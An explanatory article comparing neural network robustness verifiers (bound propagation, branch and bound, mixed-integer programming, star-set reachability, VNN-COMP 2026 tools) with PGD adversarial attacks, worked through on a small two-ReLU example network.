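# Comparing robustness verifiers with adversarial attacks: what run times show when methods return different answers

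## The robustness question and a small example network

A neural network classifier assigns an input, such as an image, to one of a fixed set of classes. Small changes to the input can change the assigned class. Light vandalism on a stop sign can make a car's vision system miss the sign, and a minor edit to a piece of malware might get it past a detector. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) gives both examples and calls robustness the most-studied correctness property of neural networks.

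A network is robust at a given input if no change to that input within a stated limit alters the predicted class. Researchers can search for a single input within the limit that changes the class (an attack), run a program that tries to prove or refute robustness (a verifier), or compute every output that the network can produce from the permitted inputs. Papers often compare these methods by run time, so it matters what each one can establish.

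### Scores, ReLU units and the example

Inside a network, numbers pass through layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by fixed weights, adds fixed constants and applies a simple nonlinear function. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, write this, apart from the layer numbering, as

σ(Wz + b),

where z holds the incoming numbers, W the weights and b the constants. A very common choice for σ is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(t) = max(0, t). A ReLU unit that receives a negative number outputs 0 (it is off). Otherwise it passes the number on unchanged (it is on).

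The last layer produces one score per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. Many networks then turn the scores into probabilities with a function called softmax. Softmax keeps the order of the scores, so it doesn't change the prediction.

Two inputs are enough for a useful example. Let x1 and x2 each lie between −1 and 1, and let the two hidden units (the units between input and output) be

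h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2).

This hidden layer comes from *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification* (Singh, Ganvir and colleagues, 2019), which attaches further layers to it. Here it feeds two classes instead. Class A scores a constant c, and class B scores h1 + h2. A constant score would be unusual in a real classifier, but it lets us make the network robust or not by changing only c. At the input (0, 0), both hidden units output 0, so the network predicts class A for any positive c.

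### Perturbation sets, margins and counterexamples

The perturbation set is the set of changed inputs under test. For an input x0 and a limit ε, the usual choice is

X = {x : ‖x − x0‖∞ ≤ ε},

where ‖·‖∞ is the largest change to any single coordinate. Albarghouthi's example is a handwritten digit of 28 × 28 pixels with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, and ε = 0.1. Each of the 784 pixels may then move by up to 0.1, independently of the rest. In the two-input network, x0 = (0, 0) and ε = 1 give the whole input square. Either set contains infinitely many inputs, so nobody can settle the matter by trying them all.

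Local robustness is the property that every input in X gets the same predicted class. If a is the class that the network predicts at x0, and f_j(x) is the score of class j at x, the property reads

f_a(x) > f_b(x) for every x in X and every class b other than a.

A locally robust prediction can still be wrong. If a network classifies an image of a 7 as a 1, and does the same for every slightly changed version, it is locally robust at that image. Some papers, including *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026), define robustness using the true label instead of the predicted class. Under that definition, a misclassified image fails even without any perturbation.

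The margin against a rival class b is f_a(x) − f_b(x), and a counterexample is an input in X that gets a different class, which means that some margin there is negative. The whole question therefore comes down to one number, the smallest margin:

m* = min over x in X and b ≠ a of f_a(x) − f_b(x).

If m* is positive, the network is robust at x0, and if m* is negative, a counterexample exists. Kaulen and colleagues frame the problem this way, as determining the sign of a minimum. Computing m* exactly is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it quickly for every network. But a verdict requires only the sign, which a method can often determine without finding the minimum.

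Whether a value of exactly zero counts as robust is a matter of convention. Liu and colleagues require a strictly higher score, so a tie already breaks robustness. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, count zero as satisfying the property, and Albarghouthi assumes that ties do not occur. The formula above follows the strict convention. Results this close to the boundary are fragile under any convention, because the definitions use exact real numbers and computers round. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, warn that whether a point extremely near the boundary counts as a counterexample can depend on the numerical details of how a machine runs the network.

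### Every output the example can produce

The reachable set is the set of all outputs that the network produces from the perturbation set:

R = {f(x) : x in X}.

In the example, it is useful to work out the reachable set of the hidden pair (h1, h2), one step before the scores, because that set does not depend on c.

Start with the two sums before ReLU, s = x1 + x2 and t = x1 − x2. For any two numbers, |x1 + x2| + |x1 − x2| equals twice the larger of |x1| and |x2|. Both are at most 1, so |s| + |t| ≤ 2. Conversely, every pair (s, t) that satisfies this inequality comes from a permitted input, namely x1 = (s + t)/2 and x2 = (s − t)/2. The pair (s, t) therefore fills a diamond with corners (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (0, −2), and nothing else. ReLU then acts on each quarter of the diamond differently:

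- Where s and t are both at least 0, both units are on and no point moves. This quarter is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2).
- Where s is at least 0 and t is negative, h2 is off. The point drops to (s, 0), on the bottom edge of that triangle.
- Where s is negative and t is at least 0, h1 is off, and the point moves to (0, t) on the left edge.
- Where both are negative, everything collapses to (0, 0).

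Only the quarter with both units on contributes anything new, because the triangle already contains the points where the rest of the diamond lands. The exact reachable set of (h1, h2) is the triangle

h1 ≥ 0, h2 ≥ 0, h1 + h2 ≤ 2.

Goubault, Palumby and colleagues (2021) discuss the same pair of units in *Static analysis of ReLU neural networks with tropical polyhedra* and give the same bounds. Two units meant four cases to check, but a layer of n units can mean 2ⁿ, so nobody does this calculation case by case for a large network.

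The margin of class A over class B is c − (h1 + h2). Over the triangle, h1 + h2 is largest on the slanted edge, where it equals 2, so the smallest margin is m* = c − 2. The network is robust exactly when c is above 2. With c = 3, the smallest margin is 1, and no permitted change flips the class. With c = 1.5, the input (1, 0) is a counterexample because it gives h1 = h2 = 1, so class B scores 2 and class A scores 1.5. Every other permitted input with x1 = 1 is also a counterexample.

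Counterexamples can also be scarce. They fill about 2.6 per cent of the input square at c = 1.9 and about 0.25 per cent at c = 1.99. At c = 1.9, there is a better than three in four chance that ten random inputs will all be classified as A. Real attacks use much better search methods, typically following the network's gradient towards lower margins, but they are still heuristics, and Kaulen and colleagues note that they can miss counterexamples.

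### Sets that are too large or too small

Exact reachable sets are rarely affordable, so methods often settle for a set that is easier to compute. An over-approximation O contains the reachable set and perhaps more. An under-approximation U lies inside it. Kopetzki and Günnemann (2020), in *Reachable Sets of Classifiers and Regression Models*, use both kinds:

U ⊆ R ⊆ O.

If every point in O has a positive margin, then so does every reachable point, and the network is robust. A point in O without a positive margin doesn't settle whether the network is robust, since the network may never produce that point. One such point in U shows that the network is not robust, because every point in U is reachable. If all points in U have positive margins, other points in R still may not.

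In the example, h1 and h2 each range from 0 to 2 when taken separately, and the square with those sides is an over-approximation of the triangle. It contains the corner (2, 2), which no input reaches, and there h1 + h2 is 4. The inputs between −0.5 and 0.5 give an under-approximation, a smaller triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), where h1 + h2 is at most 1. The table gives the smallest margin over each set and the conclusion it supports.

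| c | True answer | Square (over-approximation) | Small triangle (under-approximation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | not robust | −3.5, no conclusion | −0.5, not robust |
| 1.5 | not robust | −2.5, no conclusion | 0.5, no conclusion |
| 3 | robust | −1, no conclusion | 2, no conclusion |
| 5 | robust | 1, robust | 4, no conclusion |

For c between 1 and 4 neither set decides anything, although the true answer is perfectly definite everywhere except at the tie.

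A definition can lose information in a similar way. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2026) reduces the reachable set to one interval of scores per class, and treats local robustness as the condition that the true class's lowest score exceeds every other class's highest. That condition is sufficient for robustness but not necessary. Suppose class A scored x1 + 0.5 and class B scored x1. Their intervals, −0.5 to 1.5 and −1 to 1, would overlap, even though class A leads by 0.5 at every input. The intervals leave out the fact that the two scores move together, just as the square leaves out the fact that h1 and h2 cannot both be 2.

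The output that a counterexample produces is an under-approximation of the reachable set, consisting of a single point. Kopetzki and Günnemann describe an attack as computing one point of the reachable set without computing the set itself.

### Sound and complete

*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) defines a verifier as a function with three possible values: 1 for a proof of robustness, −1 for a counterexample and 0 for an inconclusive run. A verifier is sound if it never returns 1 when a counterexample exists. It is complete if it always returns 1 or −1, given enough time.

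Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that returns 0 to every question is sound. A program that checks only the square in the example is also sound, but it is incomplete because it cannot reach an answer at c = 3. An attack that finds no adversarial example has not settled the question, so inferring "robust" from that result is unsound.

Authors define soundness and completeness differently. A tool might check the square at c = 3, find the corner (2, 2) with its margin of −1, and report "not robust". Liu and colleagues would still call this tool sound, because their definition of soundness covers only reports that the property holds; they would count the false alarm against its completeness. Boetius and colleagues would call it unsound, because their definition of soundness requires genuine counterexamples as well as valid proofs.

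*Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (Jeary, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) uses a different definition of completeness, under which a verifier must be able to compute the exact lowest and highest value of each output. A robustness verdict requires much less. At c = 3, a tool can stop with a final answer once it has shown that the margin stays above 0.1, even though it hasn't computed the true minimum of 1.

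### One network, several answers

Suppose someone times an attack, a yes-or-no verifier and a set computation on the example with c = 3. The attack returns the lowest margin it found, perhaps the true minimum of 1 at the input (1, 0), but without a counterexample it has proved nothing. The verifier returns "robust", which settles the question for this value of c. The set computation returns the triangle, which gives the verdict for every c. The triangle can also answer later questions, such as how large h1 + 2·h2 can get (4, at the corner (0, 2)), which Singh and colleagues need to know about these two units. Liu and colleagues list another kind of result, the distance from x0 to the nearest input that breaks the property. In this network that distance is c/2, or 1.5 when c = 3, if the inputs may leave the original square. At c = 1.5, an attack that finds (1, 0) has found a counterexample,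 which settles the robustness question as firmly as any verifier could. The run times alone do not show whether a method produced a single input, a proof or a whole set.

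## From a yes-or-no verdict to a full output set: what verifiers compute and return

A robustness verdict depends only on the sign of the smallest margin, m*, so a verifier can start with a quickly computed lower bound on m* and do more work only if that bound doesn't determine the sign. A tool that computes the whole reachable set can't stop early in this way, because it must find every output, including the ones that are obviously harmless.

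### Bound propagation

Bound propagation carries bounds on the input through the network, layer by layer, to the scores. The simplest version is interval arithmetic, which gives every unit a lower and an upper bound. In the example network, x1 and x2 lie between −1 and 1, so the sums s = x1 + x2 and t = x1 − x2 each lie between −2 and 2. After ReLU, h1 and h2 each lie between 0 and 2, which gives the square used earlier as an over-approximation. In this square, h1 + h2 is at most 4, so the margin is at least c − 4.

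The intervals for s and t are exact. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) points out that interval arithmetic is always optimal for the first layer, because the inputs vary independently. The bound becomes loose one step later, when the method adds the largest h1 to the largest h2.

A zonotope keeps some of the dependence between units. It consists of a centre plus a list of direction vectors, each scaled by a coefficient between −1 and 1, and several units can share a coefficient. In the example, x1 and x2 themselves can serve as the first two coefficients, so the zonotope represents s and t exactly. The trouble starts at ReLU, which bends at zero. DeepZ, a zonotope method from 2018, covers the bend with a slanted band. If a unit's input z ranges from a negative number l to a positive number u, DeepZ replaces ReLU(z) by

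λz + μ + μe, with λ = u/(u − l) and μ = −lu/(2(u − l)),

where e is a fresh coefficient between −1 and 1. Here l = −2 and u = 2, so λ and μ are both ½:

h1 = ½(x1 + x2) + ½ + ½e1

h2 = ½(x1 − x2) + ½ + ½e2.

In the sum, x2 cancels, leaving x1 + 1 + ½e1 + ½e2, which is at most 3. The true maximum is 2. The table gives the resulting lower bounds on the margin.

| c | Intervals (c − 4) | Zonotope (c − 3) | Exact (c − 2) |
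|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 0.5, robust | 1.5, robust | 2.5, robust |
| 3.5 | −0.5, no conclusion | 0.5, robust | 1.5, robust |
| 2.5 | −1.5, no conclusion | −0.5, no conclusion | 0.5, robust |

The network is robust in every row. At c = 4.5 a verifier can stop after the interval calculation, since a better bound would not change the verdict. At c = 3.5 it needs the zonotope bound, and at c = 2.5 neither bound is tight enough to prove robustness.

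Other tools propagate two linear functions of the input for each unit, a lower bound and an upper bound. For a ReLU that might be on or off, the upper bound is the straight line u(z − l)/(u − l). *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes this relaxation as part of Planet, an early verifier. In the example, the upper bounds are (s + 2)/2 and (t + 2)/2, which add up to x1 + 2, so the bound on h1 + h2 is again 3.

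Verifiers can also combine fast and slow methods of computing bounds within one run. Tjeng and colleagues start with interval arithmetic and use linear programming, which is slower but gives tighter bounds, only for units that could still be either on or off. If a unit's upper bound is 0 or below, the unit is off for every permitted input, so there is no need to refine its bounds further. On one classifier of handwritten digits, dropping this policy raised the average time spent on bounds from 3.44 to 7.66 seconds per image.

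### Branch and bound

When the bound does not determine the sign, branch and bound splits the problem into parts and bounds each one. Bunel and colleagues show that several verifiers with different origins are versions of this procedure. They differ in which part they process next, how they split it, and how they compute its bounds.

The cut can go through the input region or through an undecided ReLU, meaning one that is on for some permitted inputs and off for others. Take c = 2.5, where the zonotope failed, and cut at h1:

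- With h1 off, only h2 contributes. It is at most 2, so the margin is at least 0.5 and this part is finished.
- With h1 on, h1 equals s exactly, but the relaxation of h2 still allows a total of 3. The margin bound stays at −0.5, so this part needs a second cut, at h2.
  - If h2 is also on, the total is s + t = 2·x1, which is at most 2.
  - If h2 is off, the total is s, which is also at most 2.

The verifier has now finished three parts that together cover the input square, each with a margin of at least 0.5, so the network is robust. Cutting the square in half at x1 = 0 works less well here, because in the right-hand half the relaxation still allows a total of 8/3, which exceeds 2.5.

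To find m* itself, the algorithm would maintain an upper and a lower bound on it and continue until the two nearly met. To reach a verdict, Bunel and colleagues start the upper bound at 0. The algorithm then discards any part whose lower bound is positive and halts as soon as it finds an input with a negative margin. The method in *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) stops under the same two conditions, when the lowest bound over all the parts rises above 0 or when some part yields a violation. At c = 1.5, the input (0.8, 0) has a margin of −0.1, so a verifier that tries this input can stop there, even though the smallest margin is −0.5.

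A verifier sometimes proves a property without searching. When Bunel and colleagues run Planet on a small network of their own, it exits before its main loop because the initial bound is enough to prove the property.

The choice of cut has a large effect on harder problems. Bunel and colleagues found input cuts very effective on small networks with few inputs, but often inadequate on large ones. An image has thousands of input coordinates, and their best rule for choosing a coordinate first computes bounds for each one. Cutting at ReLUs gives far more options, but they designed a rule that ranks them with little computation.

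Branch and bound is complete for ReLU networks because, after enough splits, every unit is either on or off in each part, which makes the network linear there. In practice, verifiers run under a time limit, and Tjeng and colleagues observe that a complete verifier then behaves like an incomplete one and resolves only some of the questions. With more time it can resolve more of them, while a tool that computes a single bound returns the same bound regardless of the time allowed.

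### Mixed-integer programming

A verifier can also hand the whole problem to a general-purpose solver. Mixed-integer programming deals with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each undecided ReLU gets a variable δ that is 0 when the unit is off and 1 when it is on. For h1, with s between −2 and 2, the constraints are

h1 ≥ 0, h1 ≥ s, h1 ≤ 2δ, h1 ≤ s + 2(1 − δ).

Setting δ = 0 forces h1 to be 0, and setting δ = 1 forces h1 to equal s, so the constraints describe ReLU exactly.

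Tjeng and colleagues then pose the yes-or-no question of whether any permitted input gives a rival class the higher score. In the example, the solver looks for an input with h1 + h2 greater than c. At c = 2.5 no solution exists, so the network is robust. At c = 1.5 the solver returns a solution whose x1 and x2 values form a counterexample. The solver never has to minimise the margin, although it could with the same constraints.

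This approach resembles branch and bound. If δ can take any value between 0 and 1, adding the two upper constraints gives h1 ≤ (s + 2)/2, which is the same line Planet uses. The solver's first relaxation therefore also allows a total of 3, and the solver must branch on the δ variables to get below that.

Good bounds matter more here than the search does. On the digit classifier mentioned above, with ε = 0.1, Tjeng and colleagues' solver explored an average of 1.91 search nodes per image, with a median of 0. When they computed the bounds over all valid images instead of over the perturbation set, the average rose to about 650 nodes and the solving time rose from 0.08 to 56 seconds. With good bounds, their verifier handled networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs. For one digit classifier, it found counterexamples for 4.38 per cent of the test images and proved the rest robust.

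### Exact reachable sets

Exact set computation also cuts sets at undecided ReLUs, but it can't discard a part just because that part is safe. The best-known example is NNV (Tran, Yang and colleagues, 2020), a MATLAB tool from Vanderbilt University that carries a set through the network layer by layer. At each ReLU, it checks whether the corresponding coordinate takes both positive and negative values in the set. If so, it cuts the set in two at zero, keeps the positive piece as it is, and sets that coordinate to 0 throughout the negative piece.

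NNV stores each piece as a star set. Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *NNV3*, which presents the latest version of the tool, define it as

{ a + α1·v1 + … + αm·vm : Pα ≤ q },

where a is an anchor point, the v's are direction vectors, and Pα ≤ q is a list of linear inequalities on the coefficients. A zonotope is the special case in which the inequalities only keep each coefficient between −1 and 1. The additional inequalities allow a star set to represent a cut exactly.

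For the example network, the input square is a star with anchor (0, 0) and directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the coefficients α1 and α2 are x1 and x2. The first layer's weights turn the directions into (1, 1) and (1, −1) and do not change the inequalities. At h1, the tool makes two copies of the star. It adds the inequality α1 + α2 ≥ 0 to one copy. It adds α1 + α2 ≤ 0 to the other and sets the first coordinate of each of that copy's directions to 0. In both copies, h2 takes positive and negative values, so the tool splits each copy again. The four resulting stars match the four cases worked out earlier by hand: the triangle, its bottom edge, its left edge and the point (0, 0).

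The set computation needs these four pieces for every c, but the verifier needed three parts at c = 2.5 and no cuts at c = 3.5.

NNV may have to solve linear programs to find out whether a ReLU cuts a star. Yang, Tran and colleagues (2020), in *Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices*, avoid this by storing each piece as a face lattice, which lists all the piece's corners, edges and higher-dimensional faces and records which face lies in which. They can then test for a cut by evaluating the ReLU's input at every corner. If some values are positive and others negative, the ReLU cuts the piece. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the list becomes unwieldy in high dimensions.

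A network with m undecided ReLUs can produce up to 2^m pieces. The actual numbers are far smaller, though still large. In one group of control networks, Yang and colleagues counted 25,312 pieces for a network with 1,427 ReLUs and 462,833 for one with 3,057. A network with 3,822 ReLUs produced only 236,062, so the number of ReLUs alone is a poor predictor of the number of pieces. A ReLU adds pieces only if the inputs reaching it include both negative and positive values, which depends on the weights and the size of the input set.

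The effect of the input set is clearest when the network stays the same. In *Reachability Analysis of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Yang, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2021) varied one pixel of a small colour image. They obtained 42,931 output sets in 49 seconds with ε = 0.02, and 2,722,864 in 49 minutes with ε = 0.10. Perturbation sets usually let every pixel vary, not just one.

Computing an output set isn't always slower than reaching a verdict. Yang and colleagues (2020) also ran Marabou, a verifier that returns only a verdict, in its divide-and-conquer mode on the four control networks. It timed out after ten hours on each one, while the face-lattice method computed the exact output set of all four. On a wide network with a single hidden layer, Marabou was faster, taking 157 seconds compared with 803 for the face-lattice method.

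NNV can also relax the ReLUs instead of splitting them, which gives a single outer set (an over-approximation) with much less computation. Tran and colleagues compared the options on ACAS Xu, a family of 45 small networks that recommend manoeuvres to help aircraft avoid collisions. The property they checked was a linear condition on the output scores over a box of inputs, so it has the same mathematical form as robustness.

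| Method | Proved safe | Proved unsafe | Undecided | Total time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zonotope (outer set) | 2 | 0 | 43 | 3 |
| Approximate star (outer set) | 29 | 0 | 16 | 52 |
| Exact star | 42 | 3 | 0 | 1,371 |

The approximate star verified 29 of the 42 safe networks in a small fraction of the time. Neither outer set was enough to identify any of the three unsafe networks. (The paper's results key swaps the labels for safe and unsafe, but its discussion makes clear which is which.)

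### The set of all bad inputs

If a tool stores where each output piece came from, it can also work backwards. On each piece the network is a linear function, y = Mx + d, over a known region of inputs. Suppose an output is bad when aᵀy + b < 0. Substituting for y gives

(aᵀM)x + (aᵀd + b) < 0,

which is a linear condition on the input. The inputs in the region that satisfy it are exactly the bad inputs for that piece, and the union over all pieces is the complete set of counterexamples. With star sets the step is especially simple, because the input and output stars share the same coefficients. NNV adds the condition to the list of inequalities and applies the longer list to the input star.

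In the example with c = 1.5, an output is bad when h1 + h2 exceeds 1.5. Where both units are on, the sum is 2·x1, so inputs are bad when x1 > 0.75. Where only h1 is on, they are bad when x1 + x2 > 1.5, and where only h2 is on, they are bad when x1 − x2 > 1.5. No input is bad where both units are off. The three bad regions together cover about 14 per cent of the input square.

Yang and colleagues (2020) computed the exact set of inputs in the permitted range that violate the property for one of the ACAS Xu networks. The set is a union of 104 polytopes.

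### What can be derived from what

One reasonable way to rank these answers by how informative they are is to place one above another if someone who has the first can work out the second without going back to the network. In the table, a verdict means only "robust" or "not robust", although most verifiers also return a counterexample with "not robust".

| Answer | Can prove robustness | Can refute robustness | Names a bad input | Smallest margin |
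|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterexample | no | yes | yes | an upper bound, once evaluated |
| Verdict | yes | yes | no | sign only |
| Lower bound on the margin | yes, if positive | no | no | a lower bound |
| Outer set | yes | no | no | a lower bound |
| Inner set | no | yes | no | an upper bound |
| Exact output set | yes | yes | no | exact value |
| Set of all bad inputs | yes, if empty | yes | yes, all of them | sign only |

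Some of these results can be derived from others. The exact output set gives the exact margin, which gives the verdict. An outer set gives a lower bound on the margin and can also be used to check other properties of the output. A counterexample implies the verdict "not robust", but that verdict alone doesn't provide a counterexample. The set of all bad inputs also gives the distance from x0 to the nearest one.

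The exact output set and the set of all bad inputs cannot be ranked against each other, because neither can be computed from the other. At c = 1.5, the triangle contains the bad output (1, 1), but a reader cannot tell from the triangle that the input (1, 0) produced it. The set of bad inputs is empty at both c = 2.5 and c = 5, so a reader cannot use it to distinguish a smallest margin of 0.5 from one of 3. A tool that stores each output piece with its input region and linear map has both sets, and only this combination ranks above everything else in the table.

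Outer and inner sets are also incomparable. Kopetzki and Günnemann's method RsO returns an outer set, and their RsU returns an inner set. An outer set can never refute local robustness, because it always contains the output at x0, where the margin is positive, and it doesn't rule out that this is the only output the network produces. An outer set can refute other safety properties, but only if the entire set is unsafe. NNV therefore runs a separate search for counterexamples when an outer set leaves a property undecided. In a cruise-control study, Tran and colleagues had it try 1,000 random inputs, and it returned "unknown" if none of them violated the property.

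An inner set has the opposite limitation, because it can omit outputs that the network can produce. Yang and colleagues (2021) build one by following both halves of a cut only at the units that most affect the output. At every other unit, they keep only the half with more corners. For the one-pixel problem with ε = 0.10, the fastest setting produced 143 sets in 5 seconds, compared with more than 2.7 million from the exact computation. They use such sets to look for counterexamples. SobolBox, an entrant in the 2026 competition, goes further and reports that a property holds when its sampled range of outputs contains no violation. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound".

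A larger outer set can give a better margin bound than a smaller one. In the example, neither set contains the other. The square has area 4 and the zonotope has area 7, because the zonotope includes negative values of h1 and h2 that no ReLU can output. The zonotope still gives the better bound because it leaves out the corner (2, 2), where the margin over the square is worst.

*Data-Driven Assessment of Deep Neural Networks with Random Input Uncertainty* (Anderson and Sojoudi, 2020) gives an example in which the tightest estimate fails outright. The input is a random point in the diamond |x1 − 1| + |x2| ≤ 1, and the network applies ReLU to each coordinate. An output is safe if its second coordinate is at least −0.5. ReLU never returns a negative number, so every output is safe. The exact output set is a triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 1).

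Now suppose the estimate has to be a circle. The smallest circle around this triangle has centre (1, 0) and radius 1. It cannot certify the network because it reaches down to −1 in the second coordinate, well inside the unsafe region. The larger circle with centre (1, 1) and radius √2 also contains the triangle, and it can certify the network because its lowest point is at about −0.41. When Anderson and Sojoudi computed their circles from random samples, the smallest circle failed, while a larger one chosen with the safety condition in mind succeeded.

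The method maximises the lowest safety level in the set minus λ times a penalty for the set's size. Setting λ to 0 optimises only the certificate, while a very large λ optimises only the tightness of the estimate. On a deeper network with five inputs, the set for λ = 0 was far too large to describe the outputs usefully, but it gave the best safety level of the three settings tested, 42.72 against 42.48 for the tightest set. The guarantees are probabilistic because they come from samples. In that experiment, the set contains at least 90 per cent of the random outputs, with confidence 0.99999.

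The failure comes from using circles, and the exact triangle would have certified the network immediately. But every outer-set method has to use some family of shapes. A benchmark that scores these methods by the volume of their sets could therefore rank a method higher even though it proves less.

### How the 2026 tools work

The tools in the 2026 competition combine these techniques, and most stop once they reach a verdict. Ladner and colleagues report that the best performers run linear bound propagation on graphics processors (GPUs) inside a branch-and-bound search.

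α,β-CROWN, which took first place, is the standard example. It computes a linear lower and upper function for each unit and then improves the bounds by gradient ascent, which is the α in its name. In the example network this step would achieve nothing. The adjustable part is the slope of the lower functions, and the margin there depends only on the upper ones, so the tool would have to split. The β part feeds the conditions from each split ("h1 is on") into the bound computation. The tool can also add further linear constraints, called cutting planes, to tighten the bounds. For smaller networks it can pass the problem to a mixed-integer solver along with the bounds it has already computed.

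NNV searches for counterexamples first. It runs the network on a fixed number of samples and stops if one violates the property. Otherwise it computes a coarse outer set, then a tighter one, then the exact set where that is feasible, stopping as soon as one of them proves the property. So although NNV can construct the set of all bad inputs, it can finish a competition problem without constructing any set. For networks these methods cannot handle, NNV has a sampling mode that scales further but gives only probabilistic guarantees. Tumlin and colleagues present this mode as a response to the exponential complexity of exact analysis.

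nnenum, from Stony Brook University, also works with star sets and runs on ordinary processors. It uses several levels of abstraction to gain speed, but remains complete for ReLU networks.

CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, propagates zonotopes on a GPU and splits on both inputs and ReLUs. *Out of the Shadows* (Koller, Ladner and Althoff, 2025) introduced CORA's distinctive step. The input and output zonotopes share coefficients, so a condition on the output also restricts the input. CORA uses this to enclose the unsafe inputs in a shrinking region.

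The example network with c = 2.5 shows why this helps. The zonotope for h1 + h2 was x1 + 1 + ½e1 + ½e2, which can reach 2.5 only if x1 is at least 0.5. Any bad input must therefore have x1 between 0.5 and 1. On that strip, s and t range only from −0.5 to 2, and a new zonotope bounds h1 + h2 by 2.4. This is below 2.5, so no bad input exists, and the proof needed no split. The enclosure is again an outer set, this time around the bad inputs. If it is empty, the network is robust, but a nonempty enclosure does not show that a bad input exists. Koller and colleagues report that the step significantly reduces the number of splits.

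The runner-up, vibecheck, includes nearly every method in this section: bound propagation, zonotopes, star sets, mixed-integer programming and a GPU branch-and-bound solver. Its developers at Stony Brook built it over two months with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code.

SuperSimple is at the other extreme. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University entered it as a minimal baseline. It runs a PGD attack, then tries two kinds of linear bound propagation, and returns "unknown" if none of these settles the question. It does no splitting. It includes the attack because bound propagation alone cannot return a counterexample.

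## How PGD attacks are compared with verifiers

When researchers compare a verifier with an attack, they usually choose projected gradient descent (PGD), which starts from a random permitted input and moves step by step towards lower margins. A failed attack does not show whether the network is robust, so PGD's accuracy figures and run times are both hard to compare with a verifier's.

### The algorithm

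PGD picks a random point p₀ in the perturbation set and then repeats

pₜ₊₁ = Π(pₜ − α · sign(∇m(pₜ))).

Here m(p) is the margin at p over the strongest rival class. Each entry of the gradient ∇m(p) is the rate at which the margin changes with one input coordinate. Taking the sign turns each entry into −1, 0 or 1, so every coordinate with a nonzero entry moves by the step size α.

The projection Π brings the point back if the step has left the perturbation set. For the usual set, it simply moves any coordinate that is more than ε from its original value back to that limit. Image pixels must also stay within the valid brightness range. For a zonotope-shaped set, the projection would itself be an optimisation problem.

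The user chooses the number of steps, the number of restarts and α. If the attack finds no counterexample within its steps, it starts again from a new random point, until it has used all its restarts. Each step needs one forward pass to compute the scores and one backward pass to compute the gradient.

Many implementations increase a training loss such as cross-entropy instead of lowering the margin. The steps are the same when there are only two classes, because the loss then depends only on the margin, but they can point in different directions when there are more.

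### PGD on the example network

At c = 1.5, the margin in the example network is 1.5 − (h1 + h2). The diagonals of the input square divide it into four triangles of equal area, and the gradient is constant in each.

| Part of the square | Units on | Margin | Direction of a PGD step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | both | 1.5 − 2·x1 | right |
| Top | only h1 | 1.5 − x1 − x2 | right and up |
| Bottom | only h2 | 1.5 − x1 + x2 | right and down |
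| Left | neither | 1.5 | none |

Suppose the random start is (−0.2, 0.6), in the top triangle, and α is 0.25.

| Step | Point | h1 | h2 | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (−0.2, 0.6) | 0.4 | 0 | 1.1 |
| 1 | (0.05, 0.85) | 0.9 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 2 | (0.3, 1) | 1.3 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 3 | (0.55, 1) | 1.55 | 0 | −0.05 |

The second step would have taken x2 to 1.1, so the projection sets it to 1. The third step reaches a counterexample. Two more steps would reach (1, 1), where the margin has its true minimum of −0.5.

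With this step size, seven steps are enough from any start in the top, right or bottom triangle. A four-step attack would fail from some of these starts. For example, from (−0.9, 0.95) it reaches only (0.1, 1), where the margin is still 0.4.

If the attack starts in the left triangle, where x1 is below −|x2|, both ReLU units are off and the gradient is zero, so the point never moves and the attack fails however many steps it takes. The same happens at the original input (0, 0) in common software, which sets the slope of ReLU at zero to 0. An attack that always started there would therefore never find a counterexample in this network.

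Restarts solve the problem here. A random start misses only if it lands in the left triangle, which fills a quarter of the square, so k independent starts all miss with probability 0.25ᵏ. That is 25 per cent for one start, about 0.1 per cent for five, and about one in a million for ten.

These probabilities don't depend on how rare the counterexamples are. At c = 1.99, counterexamples fill only about 0.25 per cent of the square, so ten random inputs would include one about 2.5 per cent of the time. PGD still succeeds from three quarters of all starts if it has enough steps. Tjeng and colleagues describe the success rate with a single random start as the fraction of the perturbation set that lies in a basin of attraction, the set of starts from which the attack ends up at a counterexample.

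When c = 3, the network is robust. Starting from (−0.2, 0.6), PGD moves to (1, 1), where the margin is 1, and stays there. If it starts in the left triangle, the margin stays at 3. The first run has found the smallest margin, but we cannot tell this from the run.

### Upper and lower bounds on robust accuracy

Papers usually report results for a whole test set. The true robust accuracy, R, is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly throughout their perturbation sets. Computing it exactly means settling every image, so papers often report two other numbers instead:

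- Accuracy under attack, U, is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and the attack fails to break. Some of these images may have counterexamples that the attack missed, so U is at least R.
- Certified accuracy, L, is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and a verifier proves robust. Other images may be robust without a proof, so L is at most R.

The gap between them has two parts:

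U − L = (U − R) + (R − L).

The gap between U, the attack's upper bound on robust accuracy, and L, the verifier's lower bound, consists of inputs where the attack missed an adversarial example and inputs where the verifier failed to prove robustness. A ten-point gap could consist entirely of either kind. A better attack lowers U and a better verifier raises L, but neither changes the network's robustness.

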